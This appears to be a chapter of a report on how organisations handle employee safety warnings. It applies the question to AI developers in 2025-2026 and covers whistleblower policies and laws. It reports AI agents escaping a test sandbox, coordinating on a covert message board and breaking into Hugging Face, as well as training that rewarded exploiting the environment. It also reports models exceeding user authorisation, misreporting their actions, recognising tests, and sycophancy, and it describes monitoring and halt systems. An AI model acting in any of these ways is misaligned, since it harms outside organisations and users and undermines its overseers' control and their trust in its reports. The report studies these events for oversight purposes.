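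Researchers who study "voice", meaning employees' comments and suggestions about their work, separate proposals for improvement from warnings about harmful practices, which include hazard concerns. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Melissa Chamberlin, Daniel Newton and Jeffery LePine found that employees who made proposals tended to have better job performance, while those who gave warnings tended to have worse. This does not prove that warnings damage careers, since weak performers may complain more and a failing team has more to warn about. But it gives engineers reason to doubt that management will value a warning as much as a proposal.

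### How managers hear dissent

Ethan Burris tested managers' reactions more directly in a 2012 paper that combined a study of a restaurant company with experiments. Managers rated employees who challenged current practice as worse performers than those who supported it, and were less willing to back their ideas. The restaurant study shows that this pattern occurs between real managers and staff. In the experiments, Burris decided what kind of comment each manager received, so it is less likely that challengers got lower ratings because they were worse employees.

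An organisation can try to avoid this penalty by appointing a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the favoured plan. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in groups of students. A sincere dissenter prompted the others to produce more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position.

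Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey obtained a similar result in 2002 with 201 employees and managers from a range of organisations. In groups of three, real disagreement was better than devil's advocacy at stopping people from seeking only information that supported their preferred choice. The case was invented and the groups were temporary, so nobody had to keep working with the dissenter afterwards. A chairperson can appoint a devil's advocate for any meeting, but finding a sincere dissenter requires inviting people who may disagree, and Linda Ham never asked the engineers studying Columbia's wing.

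### Trials of remedies

Training people to speak up has had mixed results. In 2009, May Pian-Smith and colleagues taught 40 trainee anaesthetists the "two-challenge rule", under which a doctor questions a doubtful decision twice and then takes further action if the answer is still unsatisfactory. The trainees challenged their superiors more effectively in a second simulated operation than in the first. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the simulator.

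In a randomised trial by Daniel Raemer, Michaela Kolbe and colleagues (2016), 71 practising anaesthetists took part in a simulated operation, some of them after a workshop on speaking up. Those who had attended the workshop spoke up no more than the others. Experienced doctors may have firmer habits than trainees, or a single workshop may be too little to change what they expect to happen when they contradict a surgeon.

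In a field experiment published in 2022, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant assigned some leaders to ask their teams for criticism and others to share criticism they had received. A year later, sharing criticism had raised psychological safety, while asking for it had produced no lasting gain. Von Braun's champagne and the nurse managers who discussed their own mistakes are consistent with this result. The experiment measured how safe people felt, but did not test whether they would object to a launch.

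Reporting schemes are easier to change than people's expectations. Evans and colleagues (2007) gave some hospital units in South Australia training, easier ways to report incidents and better feedback on what happened to each report. Reporting rose more in those units than in comparison units. The comparison makes it less likely that reports rose simply because incidents did, which is a possible explanation for Boeing's Speak Up figures. But the researchers did not assign units at random or measure whether the hospitals removed the hazards.

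## Warnings inside AI developers, 2025 and 2026

AI developers test each model before deciding whether to release it. Testers are well placed to notice hazards, and like engineers before a rocket launch, they may have to object to a date that others want to keep. A release is easier to undo than a launch because the company can withdraw the model within days. But a model can also cause harm during testing, before anyone has reviewed it for release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had trouble both with releases and during testing.

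### An update that felt slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At a hypothetical rate of 1 in 100,000, 5,000 of them would have acted on a harmful answer.

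A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what caused the fault. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several scoring methods rate them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour an agreeable answer over a better one. The new score and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

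The updated model then went through OpenAI's usual checks, most of which were poorly suited to finding this fault.

| Check | What it measured | Why it missed sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful and followed the company's written principles | Some testers felt that something was off, but worried more about tone and style |
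| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Sycophancy harms users who mean no harm |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users can like a sycophantic answer |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's researchers were studying related problems, but this research was not yet part of the release process. None of the expert testers explicitly named sycophancy, though some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and favourable results from the automated tests and the user trial. It released the update because trial users liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

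Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was putting the measurements ahead of the testers' judgement. The user trial was an especially weak reason to do so, because OpenAI had partly trained the model to earn users' approval. As an invented example, suppose 10% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease triples the odds of a fault from 1:9 to 1:3, raising its probability from 10% to 25%.

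Whether a successful user trial reduces that worry depends on whether users dislike the fault. If they do, perhaps 30% of faulty updates and 90% of sound ones succeed in the trial, so a success brings the probability of a fault back down to 10%. If users enjoy the fault, faulty updates succeed as often as sound ones, and the probability stays at 25%. OpenAI treated the trial as evidence that the update was sound, but sycophancy was closer to a fault that users enjoy.

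Outcome bias may make this decision look worse than it was. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about most of them, holding back every such update would have stopped development for little benefit. But OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle, so it would probably have lost little by postponing the release to find out what bothered the testers.

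OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers noticed a symptom and reported it, and OpenAI considered their report. They are not known to have warned of serious harm, so their unease was not strictly a hazard concern. The failure came at the release decision, where the testers' vague impression had to outweigh several good results. OpenAI promised that in future it would treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each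 release, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model first. It did not say who would give the approval, or what a tester could do if the approver disagreed.

### The e-mails about monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, escaped that environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In its technical report, OpenAI said the agents did this because they were trying to solve the test tasks, and that an internal prototype it had never intended to release was mainly responsible.

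Two employees had complained about the monitoring of such tests months earlier, The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of the article, they e-mailed top executives that nobody was appropriately monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed. Two employees also told the newspaper that workers had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly.

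An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company was committed to safety, took reports of security problems seriously and had internal channels for them. He also said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In his published remarks, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange of e-mails.

A reporting channel is useful only if somebody acts on the reports. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst outside OpenAI, submitted a serious flaw in ChatGPT through the company's official scheme for reporting flaws, and nothing happened. His report reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. An employee might have better contacts than Wardle, but the two who e-mailed top executives had already gone to people with authority.

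According to the newspaper, their concern passed the first three steps and failed at the fourth because of production pressure. The evidence for this is limited, because the employees are unnamed and only one newspaper has reported seeing the messages, which it has not published in full. The Times also disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. At a company where staff often complain about security, some complaint will seem to have predicted almost any later accident. Coincidence is a less convincing explanation here because the e-mails were about test monitoring, the activity that went wrong.

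### What staff saw in May, June and July

Some OpenAI employees had more direct evidence than the authors of the e-mails. OpenAI lists the following signs of trouble in its report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | After an automatic alert, staff traced unusual network activity to agents in a cybersecurity test | The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
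| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, tightened access and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems | The next day OpenAI connected it with the break-in at Hugging Face, informed the company and began to contain the agents |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, so the first three discoveries came early enough that they could have made a difference. The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June already knew about the message board. But more than a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed, or why communication between agents mattered. The concern had stopped at the second or third step, because either nobody told the leaders or they did not understand what they heard.

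The test's purpose helps explain the advice not to stop it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, so staff may have taken signs of hacking as evidence that the test was working. They needed a clear limit on which systems the agents could access, and an instruction to stop the test when an agent crossed that limit.

The executives who received the e-mails had a general warning about monitoring, while the staff on call had evidence of a specific problem. It is not known whether anyone connected the two. The executives would have found it harder to put the schedule first if they had known that agents were already reaching the internet. The staff on call might have taken the alert to someone more senior had they known that colleagues were worried about monitoring.

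In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* that the company has also said they should have. The newspaper also reported findings by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent odd files to its servers as early as 13 May. There was no evidence of a breach at that point. He believed catching this activity in May could have prevented the larger incident. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the event of 13 May and privately told Hugging Face about his findings.

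### Whether better monitoring would have helped

Nobody has shown that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI concluded that the automatic checks in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A company can monitor a test closely without interfering with what it measures, so the need to see a model's full abilities was no reason to leave the model unmonitored.

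On the other hand, OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert in June, and staff let the test continue. The value of an alert depends on how people respond to it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that better monitoring would have raised the chance of an alert from 50% to 90%. If staff stop a test after one alert in five, the chance of stopping a dangerous test rises by 8 percentage points, from 10% to 18%. If they stop it after four alerts in five, the chance rises by 32 points, from 40% to 72%.

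Fixing the earlier flaw did not prevent the July escape, because the agents found another, previously unknown flaw. Suspending the tests until staff understood the agents' behaviour would have been more likely to prevent it. Acting in May might also have helped because some of the agents involved in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board and the internet access were available. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. As with GPT-4o, the scoring could encourage the behaviour that staff later found worrying.

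An outside investigation published in August does not settle the dispute over the e-mails. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the models, not on how executives had treated warnings from staff months earlier. OpenAI's own report also concentrates on technical lessons, and the company said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

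### Older complaints and later controls

In November, a Reuters investigation gave further evidence of staff complaints. The Indian Express carried it as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Five people said that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo about the risk of Chinese spying, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider had hacked into the company.

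Most of these complaints were about people stealing OpenAI's secrets, not about models escaping from tests. But three of the people said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test models. Employees often modified these tools without anyone checking the changes for security problems. This supports the general complaint in the e-mails, although the two news organisations' anonymous sources may overlap. OpenAI told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and invests heavily in security. Two people said it had begun to shift its strategy, and one of them said an executive had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

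OpenAI has since introduced a central system that can halt any research task within 35 seconds, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider. A second model monitors each of the most advanced models during training and can trigger a halt, so stopping no longer depends entirely on the judgement of whoever is on call. If the system breaks down, it blocks the models until staff restore it. OpenAI had already applied this rule to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest.

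Every task in which a model acts as an agent now also needs an approved explanation of why it is safe. The people who want to run the test must now show that it is safe, whereas previously the two employees apparently had to argue for delay. The value of this requirement will depend on who approves the explanations and how often they refuse, which the article does not cover.

In September, according to OpenAI, the monitoring detected a model in training that had used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. The company paused the training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with their internet access cut off. But DT Next reported that a review of past activity found other cases of unauthorised access that had gone undetected.

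### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had designed the model to handle complex tasks with less human help. In internal tests, it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking them, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These faults matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because a user who leaves an agent to work alone relies on its account of what happened.

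Jain also said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify the evaluations.

The New York Times article attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers but names none of them. Jain explained the decision in public, but the press accounts do not establish who made it, whether anyone argued for releasing the model, or whether a researcher had to take the matter to someone more senior. The people responsible for the release may simply have seen the test results and agreed that they were too poor. All four steps worked either way, but if nobody had to contradict a superior, the case is weaker evidence about how OpenAI treats employees who do.

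The researchers were better placed than the GPT-4o testers of 2025, who had a feeling that something was off. They had results comparing the new model with the old one, and they reported them when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, shortly after it had paused training because of the incident with the chatbot. The decision is consistent with the 2025 promise to let faults in behaviour block a release, though none of the accounts connects the two.

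OpenAI also had reasons to go ahead with the release. It announced the cancellation a day before its annual conference for software developers, while competing closely with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This suggests that OpenAI does not always put a release date first, even though its executives reportedly did so when they answered the two employees. However, a company earns some credit for cancelling a release publicly, while tighter monitoring of an internal test goes unnoticed.

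OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The cancellation was therefore in effect a delay of several weeks, and OpenAI later described it as one. According to the company's safety document, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version before the cancelled one, on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

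OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway. It may have judged the remaining fault much milder than the one in September. Outsiders don't know which two evaluations GPT-6.1 did worse in, so they cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 passed them or whether the standard changed.

The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a hazard harder to notice. In a hypothetical case, a model misbehaves in 1 in 10 ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see it misbehave in only 1 in 50 tests. A researcher who suspected a problem would have to argue against good test results, as the GPT-4o testers did.

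### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI, but that does not show that its competitors handled warnings better. As with aviation reports, a higher count may only mean that a larger share of cases is known. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two failures, and several of its employees have spoken to journalists. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' systems, according to DT Next. Those disclosures do not establish whether staff had warned about the tests beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its approach to safety, told The New York Times that the incidents were in some sense a problem specific to OpenAI, but added that other AI companies were not much better.

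There is some evidence of concern among Anthropic staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of what releasing these models could mean feared that executives would put profit first, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

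These are broad doubts about a whole generation of models, not a documented warning about one model that a particular manager received and answered. Mills does not say how many sources came from each company. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, made the concern public. He wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so he was not defying management.

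An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that Anthropic had tightened its testing rules and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Neither account explains whether these measures followed warnings from staff or the company's own incidents. Anthropic's employees have evidently noticed a hazard and talked about it, but little is known about what happened to their concerns at the third and fourth steps.

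One option under discussion at both companies is to keep the most capable models for internal use. The Hugging Face break-in is a strong argument against relying on this, since the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. Anthropic's spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use also removes the release decision, a definite point at which people with doubts can object. An employee worried about an internal model needs some other point at which a manager must say yes or no, such as the start of training or of each test.

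## Reporting channels and legal protection at AI developers

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. This put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. At the 20% risk of retaliation assumed earlier for the silent engineer, his expected loss would have been about $400,000, compared with her $20,000.

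In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements that stopped them from speaking about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report illegal acts, did not help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. Another collective appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026.

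Signing a letter together makes it harder for a company to single out one person. But the 2024 letter was a request for better reporting channels in general, and a tester with doubts about a particular model still needs someone to report them to.

### OpenAI's policy of January 2026

OpenAI first published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026. The new *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or the company's rules, including intentionally breaching its AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include unsafe behaviour by a model, gaps in launch procedures, insufficient safeguards against known risks, and weak monitoring.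 The concerns that two employees reportedly e-mailed to executives about the monitoring of tests would qualify.

OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns during ordinary research and launch discussions. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service that Compliance manages. Reports to the line can be anonymous, and Compliance can send questions back through it without learning who the reporter is. But if only a few people know about a problem, the content of a report may identify its author, as it may when someone reports a weakness in a new aircraft.

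After that, the two kinds of report follow different procedures.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Who looks into it | An investigator, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| Deadlines | OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within 2 business days and gives an update within 30 days | None given, though Compliance tells the reporter when the review is over |
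| Possible outcome | Disciplinary action, changes to policy | A finding that the decision is in the right hands, or escalation to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board |

OpenAI states that the review of a safety concern is "not considered a formal investigation". This is reasonable because investigators look for wrongdoing, and a dispute about safeguards is often an honest disagreement on a technical question that a compliance officer cannot settle.

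But the review mainly addresses the third of the four steps, getting a hearing. If executives have already heard a concern and decided to go ahead, Compliance can find that the right people made the decision and close the matter. Compliance can also take the concern to the board's committee, but the employee has no stated right to insist on that or to appeal. NASA's formal dissent procedure lets the dissenter appeal as far as the Administrator.

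OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. Some such exclusion is unavoidable, because an employee who raises a concern may also do poor work, but it can lead to disputes that outsiders cannot resolve. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

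Under OpenAI's policy, staff may report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. One option it lists is the California Attorney General's hotline. However, OpenAI lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI (2026) says that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

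### What changed from the 2024 version

In its first policy, which was three pages long, OpenAI (2024) treated AI safety concerns as matters for investigation only when someone had violated a law, regulation or company policy. It treated concerns about launches as concerns about business decisions and referred them to the teams responsible for the subject. An engineer's complaint about a launch team's judgement could therefore end up with that same team. The most important improvement in the 2026 policy is that the engineer can take the complaint outside that team.

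OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The 2026 policy has no such ban, though OpenAI says it cannot access the data that would reveal who used the Integrity Line.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company employees, assessed both versions of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. It objected mainly that the first gave too much control over the process to OpenAI's legal team, whose duty is to protect the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) credits the company with wholly or partly addressing 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. It calls the new policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI developer has published.

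AIWI still found no appeal process, no clear independence from management and no published measure of whether the system works. It also warned that OpenAI's promises may not be enforceable in court, because most US technology firms reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. The assessment is preliminary, and it seems too generous in welcoming the new deadlines without mentioning that OpenAI sets them out only for misconduct.

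AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern inside their company. Some of the figures behind this advice appear in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), and come from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. About 75% of successful whistleblowers there had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group of people, the relative risk of reporting internally first would be

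(95/75) ÷ (5/25) ≈ 6.3

But the 75% covers only people whose cases succeeded. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally first, the ratio falls to about 2.1, and if 95% do, there is no extra risk. AIWI expects the share in AI to be at least 75%. Reporting internally probably raises the risk, since a company cannot punish someone it does not know about, but the size of the increase can't be estimated from these figures.

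### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found a public whistleblowing policy at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic published one the following month. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. According to AIWI, staff can report anonymously through an outside service, and the report goes to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if it is about that executive. Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance with the reporting policy, which AIWI says no other leading AI developer had done publicly.

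The scope is narrower than OpenAI's. An employee who thinks a safeguard is too weak, but accepts that it meets the scaling policy, has no breach to report. The scope also shrinks whenever a company relaxes its commitments, because staff cannot report it for breaking a promise it has withdrawn. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approaches a danger limit.

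Anthropic has other policies that it has not published. In its answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, it said its whistleblowing policy also covered credible safety concerns where no specific rule had been broken, and pressure to suppress such concerns. Google said the same of its own policy. It added that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives a final outcome within 90 days, and lets staff take a concern to regulators if it misses these deadlines. These are strong commitments, but the public can read only Google's general code of conduct, which describes several ways to raise a concern and forbids retaliation.

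xAI told the same survey that its policy covers violations of the law. It has no deadlines for handling reports, and staff can take them to a manager, the personnel department, the company's lawyers or the authorities.

Meta's code of conduct mentions a whistleblower policy that the public cannot access. The company told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and dangers arising from catastrophic risks. Reports would go to its chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk, among others.

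Meta's treatment of critics gives staff reason for caution. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes how Meta enforced an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company. In July 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley asked Meta about an allegation that it had dismissed two people for helping a Senate inquiry into child safety, according to his office's announcement, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (EIN Presswire, 2026). The allegation is unproven and does not concern Meta's most advanced AI models.

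None of these companies publishes figures on how many reports it receives and what happens to them, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. By comparison, a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing. AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for AI developers to publish at least their whistleblowing policies. One developer, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

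In an anonymous AIWI survey, one AI employee expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such consequences are hard to prove, so a written ban on retaliation deters them least.

### Scores for the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of the items from international standards for whistleblowing systems and from EU law, and added some about AI. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection of reporters, investigation, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. The overall score is the average of the five group averages.

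| Company | Documents public by mid-2026 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its scaling policy | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The differences between the top three scores are too small to mean much. In July, the Future of Life Institute cut OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way communication from 10 to 0, although OpenAI's policy describes such a system. Restoring the 10 points would raise the average of that eight-item group by 1.25 and the overall score by a fifth of that, or 0.25, which would put OpenAI level with Google.

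Missing information counts as zero, so a company that provides none gets the same score as one with a bad policy. Meta did not answer the 2025 survey but answered the next one, and its score more than doubled. Some of the rise may reflect real improvements, but much of it could come from Meta describing policies it already had.

AI developers' answers to the Future of Life Institute are hard to check. In 2025 OpenAI told the institute that it fully protected disclosures to outsiders, including journalists, but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. The institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure, then lowered the score to 5 in July 2026. For its claim to meet strict deadlines, Google received 0 for acknowledging reports promptly and 2 for giving timely feedback.

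The main limitation of these scores is that they are based on documents and survey answers, so they do not show what happens to a report. The institute considers companies' track records separately, and concluded that Meta's conduct undermined its "reasonable" policy scores. Every developer except Meta scored zero in both rounds in the group on oversight of the system, which includes measuring whether reports lead to anything.

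### California's SB 53

California was the first US state to pass a whistleblower law specifically for AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties.

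The ban on retaliation covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester should qualify, but an engineer on another team who notices a hazard may not, and contractors are not covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly.

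The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer has violated the Act. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking their own framework is a violation.

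The single-incident requirement excludes harm spread across many separate cases. If a sycophantic chatbot led thousands of users to make dangerous decisions, one at a time, the total could far exceed 50 injuries without meeting the definition.

The threshold also depends on the size of the possible loss, not the expected loss. Suppose one employee sees a 1% chance of a cyberattack causing $2 billion in damage, and another sees a 50% chance of one causing $100 million. Only the first danger is large enough to qualify as catastrophic, although its expected loss is $20 million and the second's is $50 million.

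The law protects reports to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the reporter monthly updates. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

This quarterly duty is unusual because it moves a concern past middle managers even if they disagree with it. Before the Challenger launch, Mulloy and Reinartz could decide not to pass on Thiokol's objection. But a quarter is a long time in AI development. The Hugging Face break-in began only 14 days after the alert that OpenAI's staff investigated in June 2026. If directors see reports every 90 days, there is about a 16% chance that a scheduled report falls within a given 14-day period.

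AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates, quarterly reports or yearly notice of rights that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may do all of these anyway. But OpenAI opens its anonymous channel to all staff, not only those the law covers.

### European rules

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the EU's AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. Besides employees, it protects contractors, job applicants, former staff, shareholders and those who help someone make a report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true, but don't have to prove it. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

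Workers can also report directly to the authorities. In November 2025, the EU opened a secure tool for reporting AI Act concerns. An appendix to OpenAI's policy summarises when European staff may go public. They may do so if they have reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

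The Directive protects only reports of illegality, so it appears to have the weakness criticized in the 2024 letter. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who thinks such a model's safeguards are inadequate may therefore have reason to suspect a breach, even if no rule specifies which safeguards are required.

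The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that helps developers show that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, Measure 8.3 of the code gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and publishing the policy on the company's website. These examples do not give employees rights that they could enforce in court.

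### The federal bill and New York

The US has no federal whistleblower law for AI employees. Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

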